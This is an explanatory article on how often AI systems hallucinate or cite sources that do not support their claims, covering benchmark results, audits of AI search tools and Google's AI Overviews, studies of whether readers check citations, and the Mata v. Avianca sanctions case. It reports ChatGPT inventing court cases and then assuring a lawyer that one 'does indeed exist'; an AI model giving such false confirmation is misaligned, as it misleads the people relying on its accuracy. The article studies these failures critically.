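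Code needs a different procedure, because a checker that searched the web for a function defined in the answer would find nothing and wrongly report it as made up. A model therefore reads the whole response and marks it as hallucinated if any package, import or function call is made up.

These are the hallucination rates of the two models that the researchers tested with and without web search in all four fields:

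| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medicine | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Coding | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

The averages mix shares of claims with shares of coding responses. Excluding coding, search cut Claude's rate from about 71% of claims to 31%, and GPT-5.2's from 61% to 46%. Both models came out in late 2025 and their developers have since replaced them, so these rates may not hold for current models.

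Search mostly stopped the models from inventing references. On research questions, it cut the share of Claude's claims with a faulty reference from 39% to 7%, but the cited source still did not support 30% of Claude's claims and 52% of GPT-5.2's. Fan and colleagues suggest that the models often find a paper but can't open the PDF. They also note that Claude cites more encyclopedias and GPT-5.2 more research papers, which may explain part of the gap between the two.

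Outside coding, hallucinations became more common as a conversation went on. Fan and colleagues think this happens because models build on their own mistakes. They found that 4–20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer came up again later. Most didn't, so this can only be part of the explanation. The follow-up questions may also have asked for more obscure details. In coding, hallucinations became less common, perhaps because the follow-ups narrowed the task to fixing a single function.

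### How often a flag is right

The chance that a flagged claim is actually unsupported depends partly on how common unsupported claims are, so even a checker with an agreement rate of 88% can raise many false alarms. Suppose an answering system makes 1,000 claims, of which 110 are unsupported, and a checker catches 85% of the unsupported claims but wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. It then flags about 94 unsupported claims and 89 sound ones, so about half of its flags are false alarms.

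This checker gives the right verdict on 89% of the 1,000 claims. A program that never flagged anything would do equally well, because 890 of the claims are supported. An agreement rate is therefore of little use unless the reader knows how many of the test claims were unsupported.

The same checker does better or worse as the share of unsupported claims changes:

| Unsupported claims per 1,000 | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
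|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 255 | 70 | 78% |
| 110 | 94 | 89 | 51% |
| 20 | 17 | 98 | 15% |

The error rate in the top row is close to Claude's with search on HalluHard. At that rate, most flags would be correct. As answering systems improve, a checker has to improve too, or most of its flags will be false.

A flag that is right half the time can still help a reader decide which claims to check. In the middle row, a reader who checked the 183 flagged claims against their sources would find 94 of the 110 unsupported ones, while checking 183 claims at random would turn up about 20. But a system that automatically deleted every flagged claim would remove almost as many supported claims as unsupported ones. It would also be wrong to label the other 817 claims "verified", because about 16 of them (2%) are unsupported, and a reader who trusted the label would have no reason to look for them.

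The checker's errors also distort the overall rate here, whereas they can cancel out in a FActScore. The checker misses 16 unsupported claims and wrongly flags 89 supported ones, so an audit that relied on it would report 18% of claims as unsupported when the true figure was 11%. Auditors can correct for this if they know both error rates, which they can estimate by having people check a sample of flagged and unflagged claims.

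With a stricter threshold for flagging claims, the software would raise fewer false alarms but miss more unsupported claims. The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A lawyer about to file a brief might accept ten false alarms to catch one misread case, while someone checking a pub quiz answer would not.

The arithmetic is based on the assumption that all unsupported claims are equally easy to catch, which is unlikely to be true. Software can usually detect that a cited paper doesn't exist, but it is more likely to miss a wrong detail attributed to a real paper on the right topic.

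## How well the citations of public AI systems hold up

In early 2023, Liu, Zhang and Liang put 1,450 queries to each of four public AI search engines (Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat) and had 34 people judge the answers. On average, citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to. The queries ranged from old Google searches to essay questions from an Oxford college's entrance exam. Some were Reddit questions so new that no engine could have copied the replies.

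One engine's answer included the claim that the James Webb Space Telescope had captured the first direct image of an exoplanet, a planet that orbits another star. The NASA page it cited was only about researchers using the telescope to confirm an exoplanet for the first time.

Answers that people rated as more helpful tended to have less precise citations. The correlation was −0.96, but it presumably compares the averages of the four products, so one unusual product could have changed it a lot. Liu, Zhang and Liang suspect copying was the cause. An engine that copies or closely paraphrases a web page gets precise citations, but the copied text may not answer the question.

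Later audits cover newer products. They differ in what they count and in who or what does the judging, so comparing most of their headline figures makes little sense.

### Medical answers and news

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, automated the checking with a system called SourceCheckup. GPT-4 wrote 1,200 questions from Mayo Clinic pages, reference articles for doctors and posts on a Reddit forum. Five models answered the questions in January 2024, and GPT-4 compared each statement with every source listed in the answer. When GPT-4 itself answered with web search, about 30% of its statements had no supporting source, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement.

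The four models without web access did worse. Only 40–70% of the web addresses they gave worked. The models had probably invented most of the rest, since an internet archive had copies of very few of them.

GPT-4's verdicts matched the majority view of three doctors on 88% of 284 test pairs, higher than the doctors' average agreement with one another. The scoring was lenient in that a source counted even if the model had attached it to a different statement.

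In February 2025, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address of each article. They used ten articles from each of 20 publishers, which made 1,600 queries, and chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original within the first three results. They scored the replies by hand. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reports that the tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. The error rate was 37% for Perplexity and 94% for Grok 3. On 200 prompts, 154 of Grok 3's citations led to error pages.

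An incorrect answer means the tool got the article, publisher or web address wrong, so the 60% isn't a rate of unsupported claims. Some publishers also block AI companies from reading their sites, so declining was often the right response. Only Copilot declined more often than it answered. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles and signalled doubt only 15 times. The paid tools, Perplexity Pro and Grok 3, got more answers right than the free versions but also more wrong, mainly because they declined less often.

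Licensing deals between publishers and AI companies didn't guarantee more accurate citations. ChatGPT identified only one of ten excerpts from the *San Francisco Chronicle*, even though the newspaper's owner has a content partnership with OpenAI.

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC followed an earlier BBC test with a much broader study, partly to find out whether the errors in that test were isolated. Twenty-two public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news in 14 languages. EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) concludes that AI "routinely misrepresents news content", whatever the language, territory or product.

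### Google's AI Overviews, claim by claim

AI Overviews are the summaries that Google places above its search results. Google has said they reach more than 2 billion people, many of whom never chose to use an AI system. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending US searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026. Google returned an overview for 13.7% of all the searches and for 64.7% of those phrased as questions.

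Xu and colleagues used xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast to split the overviews into 98,020 atomic claims and compare each claim with the full text of the cited pages. Grok gave each claim one of five labels:

| Label | Share of claims | Example of a claim | What the cited pages contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners*. | The same statement |
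| Vague | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars will end at about 10:30 p.m. | That time for the 2025 ceremony, and a typical length |
| Ambiguous | 1.4% | *Good Grief* is a 2024 film. | 2023 on one page and 2024 on another |
| Incorrect | 2.7% | Artemis II orbits the Moon. | A flight around the Moon that never enters orbit |
| Omitted | 7.0% | AXS sells tickets for Coachella 2026. | Other ticket sellers, but not AXS |

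The last three labels count as unsupported, and before rounding they add up to 11.0%. In most of these cases, the cited pages didn't contain the claim. The "vague" label seems generous, since last year's finishing time is weak support for this year's. Counting every vague claim as unsupported would raise the unsupported share to about 15%.

Other features of the study make the 11.0% too high. Xu and colleagues didn't read social media and video pages, which made up 14% of the citations. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. That assumption is extreme, but the pages must have supported some of the claims. Weather forecasts also inflated the rate. Only 48% of claims in the "Climate" category passed, compared with 94.8% in health, largely because forecast pages had changed by the time the crawler read them.

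Two people reviewed 100 of Grok's verdicts, 20 for each label, and the final human labels matched 98 of them. In the other two, Grok had overrated the support for the claim. Both were among the 40 claims in the sample that Grok had accepted, and accepted claims make up 89% of the total. If one in twenty accepted claims were unsupported, the overall rate of unsupported claims would be over 15%. The sample is too small to establish that, and the two errors may only have been about how clear the support was.

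### Oumi's test for The New York Times

A second study of AI Overviews produced much worse figures. Oumi, a start-up that offers tools for building AI models, ran it at the request of *The New York Times*. Oumi entered the questions from SimpleQA into Google in late 2025, when Gemini 2 powered the overviews, and again in early 2026, after the switch to Gemini 3. It used GPT-5 to compare each overview with the known answer, and its own model, HallOumi++, to check whether the cited sources supported the overview.

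The accuracy of Google's AI Overviews rose from 85% with Gemini 2 to 91% with Gemini 3, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. The article also reports that the share of correct answers not fully supported by their links rose from 37% to 56%.

The support figures need a correction. In Oumi's own account, by Webb (2026), in *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, 37% and 56% are shares of all the overviews compared, right or wrong. They also come from only 158 questions, those for which Oumi had reliable overviews and citations from both versions:

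| Overviews for the same 158 questions | Gemini 2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and fully supported | 52% | 38% |
| Correct, with at least one unsupported claim | 37% | 56% |
| Incorrect | 11% | 6% |

Among correct answers alone, the share with an unsupported claim rose from about 42% to about 60%. The conclusion therefore still holds, and chance would not easily explain a change this large. But accuracy on these questions rose only from 89% to 94%, a difference of about eight answers. The better-known accuracy figures of 85% and 91% come from larger samples.

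Google rejected the study. In *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*, Ortiz (2026) quotes a spokesperson who objected that the study used one AI to grade another, relied on an old benchmark full of errors, and tested questions unlike real searches.

Errors in the benchmark could distort the accuracy figures, as well as the 37% and 56%, which count only overviews that matched SimpleQA's answers. But HallOumi++ compared overviews only with their links, so such errors wouldn't affect its verdicts on whether the links supported the overviews. Google prefers a fact-checked set with about a quarter of the questions. Webb replies that Gemini models score within about 3% on the two sets.

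The complaint about AI grading is partly justified. HallOumi++ wasn't public, so outsiders couldn't repeat the test, and Oumi stood to benefit from a result that showed off its product. Webb reports that a person checked the judgements and found few mistakes, but one of the samples had only 25 overviews. However, Xu and colleagues also relied on an AI judge, as almost any study of this size has to.

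Google's strongest objection is to the questions, which OpenAI chose partly because they had made one of its older models hallucinate. Maarten Sap, a language researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told Ortiz that this objection was "somewhat valid", though he considers outside audits crucial.

The largest error counts in the press depend on doubtful assumptions. In *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day*, Chandler (2026) assumes that half of Google's 5 trillion yearly searches produce an overview and that 9% of those are wrong, which gives 225 billion wrong overviews a year. Xu and colleagues saw overviews on far fewer than half of their searches, and the 9% error rate comes from deliberately hard questions, so it probably wouldn't hold for ordinary ones.

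### Why the two studies differ so much

The headline figures of 11% and 56% measure different things. One is a share of claims, and the other is a share of overviews that contain at least one bad claim. Both studies also allow the other calculation:

| | Xu and colleagues | Webb, for Oumi |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Trending searches, about half on sport | SimpleQA |
| Overviews checked | 7,491 | 1,609 (Gemini 3) |
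| Text the judge read | Full text of the cited pages | Only the fragments that the links pointed to |
| Claims per overview | About 13 | About 3 |
| Unsupported claims | 11% | 33% |
| Overviews with an unsupported claim | 58% | 52–61% |

(Webb gives 52% for correct overviews with an unsupported claim. The upper figure adds the 9% that were incorrect, some of which may have been fully supported.)

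The two studies' results agree closely when counted by overview. That is partly a coincidence, because the overviews in one study had about four times as many claims as those in the other. The results differ threefold when counted by claim, and that gap still needs explaining.

Some of the difference probably comes from how the two teams divided the text. Xu and colleagues split sentences into single facts, while Oumi seems to have judged whole sentences. If a sentence contains four facts and each independently has an 11% chance of being unsupported, the sentence has a 37% chance of containing at least one unsupported fact, which is more than Oumi's 33%. Real failures cluster in certain overviews, so the effect would be smaller, but it could still be large.

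Oumi's judge was also given less text. It saw only fragments of the cited pages, so, like SAFE, which judges claims from search snippets, it could miss evidence elsewhere on the page. Webb acknowledges that Gemini may have used text outside the fragments. By the usual definition of support, checking the full page is the better test. But a reader who follows the link will see the fragment first and may not look further, so Oumi's stricter test may be closer to what readers experience.

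SimpleQA's questions are obscure, which presumably widened the gap as well. To separate these effects, someone would have to run both checkers on the same overviews.

Researchers can confuse rates for statements with rates for whole answers too. Xu and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 50–90% of statements from models with web access lacked full support. The range appears to come from Wu and colleagues, who reported it as a share of whole answers, mostly from models without web access.

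Whether errors are counted per claim or per report matters even more for deep-research agents, which run many searches and then write a long report. Even if only 5% of claims were unsupported, and errors were independent, there would be less than a 1% chance that every claim in a 100-claim report was supported. The share of reports with at least one error would therefore be close to useless for comparing these agents, and the share of unsupported claims would be much more informative.

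### When accuracy and support move apart

Google's overviews became more accurate while their sources supported them less often. One plausible reason is that a stronger model knows more. Chandler notes that Gemini 3 was wrong on 28% of queries in Google's own tests and does better with search. It can presumably answer many questions from knowledge stored in its parameters, so a correct answer may appear beside links that don't contain it.

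Oumi also scored different parts of an overview for the two measures. It scored accuracy only on the answer to the question, but support on everything in the overview. An overview could give the right birthplace, add an unsupported detail about the person's school, and count as correct but not fully supported. Longer overviews would therefore score worse on support even if each claim were as reliable as before. If one claim in five fails, an overview with two claims has a 36% chance of containing a failure, and one with four claims has a 59% chance. Gemini 3's overviews may have been longer, and the effect of more detail can't be separated from that of worse citing using this measure.

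As accuracy rises and support falls, a failed support check also becomes weaker evidence that an answer is wrong. If every incorrect overview in Oumi's matched sample contained an unsupported claim, about 23% of the overviews that failed the check were wrong under Gemini 2, and about 10% under Gemini 3. A reader who discarded every Gemini 3 overview without full support would therefore lose about nine right answers for each wrong one, but would have no easy way to find the 6% of overviews that were wrong if they ignored missing support.

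An answer can be wrong even when its sources are good. The Decoder describes an AI overview that found the Classical Music Hall of Fame's website, which lists the cellist Yo-Yo Ma as a member, but still included the false statement that there was no record of his induction. Another answer, based on a Facebook post, a travel blog and a Wikipedia page with conflicting information, gave the opening year of the Bob Marley Museum as 1987 instead of 1986.

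Xu and colleagues tested the role of source quality using website credibility scores that run from 0 to 1. The sites cited in AI overviews averaged 0.73, compared with 0.65 for the ordinary search results on the same page. But the correlation between a source's credibility and how well the overview's claims matched the cited text was only about 0.05. This suggests that citing more credible websites would do little to reduce unsupported claims, though it might make the supported ones more likely to be true.

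Forum AI found a similar split in 2026 when it put more than 3,100 news questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. In its *Introducing NewsBench*, Claude has the best average score for source quality, yet 41% of its answers contained at least one false claim, compared with 25% for Gemini. Many of the finance errors were small and precise, such as a share price a few dollars off, and a reader would be unlikely to notice them.

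In Forum AI's harshest result, answers about elections "failed on accuracy, bias, or source selection 90% of the time", according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Nearly 36% of the answers contained a factual error, so most of the failures must have involved bias or the choice of sources.

A reputable source can also be a poor choice for the question. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* describes an audit of six chatbots on stories from six regional BBC services, only one of which publishes in English. Nine of the ten domains the chatbots cited most were mainly in English, and English Wikipedia came first. The chatbots also did worse on Hindi news. A global English-language site may be generally accurate but give a different figure from the local report the question was based on.

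### Answers that change from day to day

Most of these audits asked each question once, but chatbots can give different answers to the same question, and Google can return different overviews for identical searches made seconds apart. The Tow Center's researchers warn that a second run of their test would probably have produced different answers. Averages over thousands of queries may stay fairly stable, but one good answer is weak evidence that the next person who asks will get the same answer.

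To build a benchmark, staff at Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. For the first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, they marked the repeated answers to 22 questions by hand, on subjects from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers. They scored the answers on factual accuracy, handling of sources and uncertainty, use of current information, consistency over time, and balance on civic questions.

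The chatbots were reliable on many questions, and none repeated the central falsehoods that circulate about the more sensitive topics. But some presented old policies or figures as current. Several gave a single answer where the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, making one nation's rule appear to apply to all four. The chatbots also did not name their sources consistently, and one abandoned a coherent answer altogether.

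The benchmark has only 22 questions, many of them specific to Britain, so it can't give a general error rate. It does reveal faults that a single test would miss, such as an answer that is right on most days but wrong on others. Consistency has to be scored alongside accuracy, because a chatbot can consistently repeat an outdated benefit rate, and it should change its answer when the government changes the rate.

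## Whether people check answers, and what citations do to their judgement

Many citations in public AI systems don't support the claims beside them. According to a common argument, cited answers are safe all the same, because

1. readers open the sources,
2. they can tell whether a source supports the claim, and
3. they change their minds when it doesn't.

To reject a wrong answer, a reader has to open the source, notice the problem and change their mind. If readers opened the source half the time, noticed the problem in half of those cases and changed their minds in half of those, they would accept seven out of eight wrong answers. Researchers call this acceptance of wrong answers overreliance.

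### How often readers open the sources

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analysed 68,879 Google searches by 900 US adults who had agreed to let an app track their browsing in March 2025. When the results page had an AI summary, people clicked a link in the summary on 1% of visits. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary. They ended their browsing session on 26% of visits to pages with a summary and 16% of visits to pages without one.

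These figures are approximate. Pew Research Center reran the searches in April to see which produced summaries, and matched clicks against only each summary's first three sources, so it probably missed some. The 8% and the 15% also come from different kinds of search. Summaries appeared for 60% of searches that began with a question word but only 18% of all searches, and someone with a quick question may have less need to click than someone looking for a website. But no plausible correction would raise the 1% enough to show that people habitually check sources.

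People seem to look at sources more often when their task is to judge an answer. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) had 12 undergraduates ask nine chat systems questions and assess the accuracy of the answers, without giving them instructions about references. On every system, the students hovered over or clicked references less than 25% of the time. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. It gave 9.5 references per answer on average, so if the 12% is a share of references and not of answers, the students opened about one source per answer.

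The students still gave average satisfaction ratings mostly above 4 out of 5, even to systems with less accurate references. Ouyang and Narechania see a possible "trust gap" here. That may be too strong, since one of the questions was why leaves change colour in the autumn, and a student could probably judge that answer without opening the references. The sample is also too small to rank the systems.

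Readers can also check an answer by asking the chatbot about it. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied 489,283 pairs of an AI answer and the user's next message, taken from two collections of real conversations. In 368,644 of these pairs, the answer contained a checkable claim or recommendation and the user's reply engaged with it. Software sorted these replies into three groups. If a chatbot cites an official notice for a Friday deadline, a user who asks "Where does it say that?" is checking, one who replies "The notice says Monday" is challenging, and one who carries on is accepting. Users checked or challenged 28.7% of the answers.

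That is a much higher rate than 1%, but it doesn't measure the same thing, because the logs don't record clicks. A user who opened a source, found that it supported the answer and moved on would count as accepting the answer. The data also leave out people who left without replying. The questioning was concentrated in certain conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five such exchanges, users questioned or disputed about 71% of answers or more, so the rate in most of the others must have been well below the average.

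Users may often have had no source to open. Biswas and Lin detected language that invoked an outside authority, such as "research" or "experts", in 31.9% of the answers, but only 1.33% contained a web address. In a small manual check, only two thirds of the detected phrases actually invoked an authority, which would lower the 31.9% to about 21%. The logs also omit some sources that users saw on screen. Only 0.5% of the Perplexity answers contain a web address, although Perplexity displays its sources. The true gap is therefore smaller than the difference between 31.9% and 1.33%, but an answer can clearly sound as if it has a source without giving one.

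Users were more likely to question or dispute answers that contained a web address than those that didn't. In these logs, links don't seem to have made people less critical. Some users may have asked for links because they already had doubts.

### Opening a source and still getting it wrong

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested how sources and explanations affect what people believe. They gave 308 people eight factual questions each, along with answers from a fictional AI called Theta. One question was whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Theta's answers came with an explanation, links to three sources, both, or neither. Each person saw every combination twice, once with a right answer and once with a wrong one.

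| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

People agreed with Theta's bare answers more often when the answers were wrong than when they were right. This is because Kim and colleagues had picked questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study got right, so the wrong answer usually looked more plausible. The overreliance rates are therefore higher than one would expect for ordinary questions, and the differences between rows are more informative than the rates themselves.

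Sources without an explanation made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones, whereas explanations made people more likely to accept right and wrong answers alike. But chatbots usually give sources and an explanation together, and when people saw both, they accepted 77% of the wrong answers, almost as many as when they saw neither. Sources also made people more confident when Theta was wrong. Without an explanation, average confidence rose from 4.9 to 5.4 on a seven-point scale.

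Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source. When a wrong answer came with sources, people opened at least one in 154 of 616 cases. They gave the right answer in 37% of those 154 cases, compared with 24% of the cases where they opened nothing. So people opened a source and rejected the wrong answer in only about 9% of the 616 cases. They rejected it without opening a source in roughly twice as many.

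Of the people who opened a source, 63% still ended up with the wrong answer. The sources were real, relevant and generally accurate, though Kim and colleagues couldn't verify every statement in them. The experiment doesn't show whether people missed the evidence or saw it and went with Theta anyway. The 13-point gain also can't be attributed entirely to opening sources, because people chose whether to click, and those who did may have been more careful in general. In an earlier study by the same team, 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT and opened sources about 64% of the time, compared with 26% in this experiment. Being observed probably makes people check more, so laboratory rates are likely to overstate how often people check in everyday use.

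### Explanations and passages

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) tested showing people evidence directly, so that they didn't need to click. In the study, 80 crowdworkers each judged whether 20 claims were true. Other people had written the claims to be deceptive, using facts from Wikipedia. One group saw only the claims. A second group also saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs, a third saw a ChatGPT verdict with an explanation based on those paragraphs, and a fourth saw both. A fifth group saw the claims with a pair of ChatGPT explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false.

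The paragraphs and the explanation raised accuracy by about the same amount, from 59% to 73% and 74%. Reading the explanation was much faster, at 1.0 minute per claim compared with 2.5 for the paragraphs. But ChatGPT, in this case GPT-3.5, gave the wrong verdict on 22% of the claims, and the average hides what happened on those:

| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
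|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Two opposing explanations | 73% | 56% |

A wrong explanation left people worse off than no help at all, and adding the paragraphs on the same screen did not solve the problem. People took the time to read them, spending 2.7 minutes per claim, and most reported basing their decisions on them. But when ChatGPT was wrong, they were right only 43% of the time, compared with 54% for people who had the paragraphs alone. Each group had only 16 people, so this difference could be due to chance. If it is real, a likely reason is that people who have already read a confident verdict tend to interpret the evidence to fit it.

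Showing people ChatGPT's explanations both for and against a claim reduced overreliance, but it also made them less accurate when ChatGPT's single verdict was right, because ChatGPT could generate a convincing explanation for a falsehood. For example, one claim was that Joe Torre ranked third among baseball managers for career wins. The explanation in favour repeated this as a fact from Wikipedia, while the one against correctly gave his rank as fifth.

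Both experiments suggest that people catch many errors by noticing a contradiction. When people in the explanation-only group correctly rejected a wrong explanation, they relied on a contradiction about 41% of the time. For example, ChatGPT called a claim about the death and burial of the American judge Charles Evans Hughes false, then gave details that confirmed it. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as 213 million out of 430 million. People agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it was consistent.

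There were only three such explanations, so some of that difference may come from the particular questions. The 70% is more worrying, because readers could have seen without a source that 213 is about half of 430. Newer models probably contradict themselves less often, and if so, their remaining errors will be harder to spot by looking for contradictions.

People can judge well whether a source supports a claim under better conditions. The two postgraduates who tested HalluHard's checker usually agreed on this, but they spent about five minutes on each claim, twice as long as the crowdworkers spent with the Wikipedia paragraphs. The difficulty may therefore have more to do with how much time and care people are willing to give than with their ability.

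### What citations do to trust

Citations can also affect people who never read them. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, invited 303 people to ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. GPT-4 wrote the answers, each of which had zero, one or five citations. Some participants got citations to pages that a Google search had found for the answer, while others got random links taken from earlier participants' questions.

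Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was too small to be meaningful, so having a citation seems to matter more than how many there are. But people already trusted answers without citations quite highly, and adding citations raised trust by less than half a point.

Ding and colleagues report that even random citations increased trust, but the evidence for this is weak. In their statistical model, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points and random ones by only 0.13, which could easily be due to chance in a sample of this size. People apparently noticed a problem with at least some of the random links. A fairer conclusion is that random citations earn much less trust than relevant ones but don't reduce trust below that of an answer without citations.

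Participants checked the citations on about 10% of the answers that had any, where checking meant only hovering over the number to see the web address. They gave lower ratings to the answers they checked. Ding and colleagues interpret this as a sign that doubt leads people to check, though finding a poor source could also lower trust. More surprisingly, people who had just uncovered a random citation didn't trust the chatbot's next few answers any less. Relatively few people were in that position, but the result suggests that finding one bad citation doesn't make readers warier of the next.

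Even when people trust an AI less, they may not change how they use it. Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) found in *PaperTrail* that 26 researchers trusted an AI less after using a tool built to match its claims to evidence, but relied on its text as much as before.

### When a check is worth the time

It can be sensible to leave a source unopened. A check is worth making if

chance of error × chance of catching it × loss from the error > cost of checking

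Suppose an answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, a check would catch 70% of errors, and acting on a wrong answer would waste 20 minutes. The expected saving from checking is 0.1 × 0.7 × 20 = 1.4 minutes, so a check saves time on average only if it takes less than that.

The 70% may be optimistic. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people who opened a source spent about a minute longer on the question and corrected Theta's errors 13 percentage points more often. Replacing 0.7 with 0.13 reduces the expected saving to about 16 seconds, and a one-minute check is then worthwhile only if an error would waste more than about 77 minutes. The questions in that experiment were unusually hard, so the real value for everyday questions is probably between the two. It depends heavily on whether the reader can find and understand the relevant sentence in the source.

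The value of a check also falls as the answers improve. In the original example, if the chance of error were 2% instead of 10%, the expected saving would be about 17 seconds. A reader who checks less as answers improve may be acting reasonably, but will catch a smaller share of the remaining errors.

This reasoning works best when the person who does the checking also suffers the loss. Someone who looks up a film's release date loses almost nothing if it is wrong. A journalist who publishes an unchecked answer saves a minute, but an error mostly harms the readers. A doctor's error likewise mostly harms the patient, so professional rules often require checks that would not be worth the professional's own time.

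To use the formula, readers also need a rough idea of how likely an error is. People who believe a chatbot never invents sources will put the chance of error at zero, so no potential loss will seem large enough to justify a check.

### Explanations that make checking easier

How hard an answer is to check depends on what comes with it. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an AI's explanation improves a person's decisions only to the extent that it helps them verify the AI's recommendation. Fok and Weld think it doesn't matter much whether the explanation accurately describes how the AI reached its conclusion.

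Fok and Weld use a maze to illustrate how people benefit from AI answers they can check. If an AI reports only that there is a way through, a person has to either trust it or solve the maze from scratch. If the AI also draws the path, the person can follow it in seconds and see whether it crosses a wall. Because checking a path is easier than finding one, the person and the AI together can do better than either could alone, which Fok and Weld call complementary performance.

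Some explanations don't help people check an AI's answer. For example, an AI that labels a hotel review as fake might highlight the words that influenced the label most, but this doesn't show whether the review is fake. Fok and Weld list 29 experiments on AI advice, and in 24 of them the explanations didn't allow people to verify the recommendation. In 21 of those 24, the person and the AI together didn't outperform whichever of them did better alone. In the other three they did, but they also did so without the explanations. In all five experiments where the explanations allowed verification, the person and the AI together outperformed either one alone.

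This is a neat result, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations counted as verifiable, and they already knew how the experiments had turned out. The results from Si and colleagues only partly fit the theory. People who saw ChatGPT's explanation were right 74% of the time, while ChatGPT alone was right 78% of the time, as one would expect if an explanation is hard to verify without evidence. People who also had the Wikipedia paragraphs could verify the explanation, but their accuracy works out to about 77%, still no better than ChatGPT's. Fok and Weld could reply that verification has to be quick, and that ten paragraphs are too many. That is plausible, but the theory becomes hard to test if any explanation that fails to help can be dismissed as too slow to verify.

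Short factual questions are among the few cases where explanations are expected to work well. If the answer is a date and the system displays the sentence from a trusted source that contains it, the reader can check it at a glance. A link to a long page helps much less, even if the page contains the same sentence.

In the maze example, a person who sees the path cross a wall knows that this path is wrong, but there might still be another way through. Similarly, a claim may be true even if the cited source doesn't support it, and finding out takes the extra work of another search.

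### Asking the chatbot to confirm its own answer

The easiest way to check an answer is to ask the chatbot whether it is sure, and Biswas and Lin count such questions as checking. *Mata v. Avianca*, a US lawsuit over a passenger's knee injury, is a well-known example of how this can fail. The passenger's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT to look for court decisions that would help his client get around a time limit for suing. ChatGPT made up several, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and Schwartz cited them in a brief. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed it without looking up any of the cases.

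Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case. It replied that *Varghese* "does indeed exist" and was available on the legal databases Westlaw and LexisNexis. It isn't certain that this reply reassured him, though people often tell the story that way. In *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, the judge, Castel (2023), noted that Schwartz's first statement implied he had asked before filing and had believed the reply. Schwartz later said he had asked only after the court threatened sanctions, when he already suspected the case was fake. Castel found the two accounts contradictory and sanctioned both lawyers and their firm.

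No matter when Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, the reply was almost useless as evidence. A test is informative only if it would probably give a different result when the claim is false. Suppose ChatGPT would confirm 95% of real cases and 90% of the ones it had invented. For a lawyer who thought *Varghese* had a 50% chance of being real, a "yes" would raise that to only 51%. If a search of a court database would fail to find 5% of real cases and all invented ones, finding nothing would lower the chance from 50% to about 5%.

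ChatGPT's confirmation came from the same weights that had produced the case, and it was continuing a conversation in which *Varghese* was already assumed to be real. Comparing answers from several new chats would have been a better test, though it would miss errors that the model makes every time. Many chatbots can now search the web when a user questions an answer. The search may bring in evidence from outside the model, but the user still has to look at what it found.

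In *Mata*, outside evidence was easy to get. The reference and docket number given for *Varghese* belonged to other cases. The clerk of the court that had supposedly decided it confirmed that nobody named Varghese had been a party to a case there since electronic filing began in 2010. Avianca's lawyers had also told the court that they couldn't find most of the cases.

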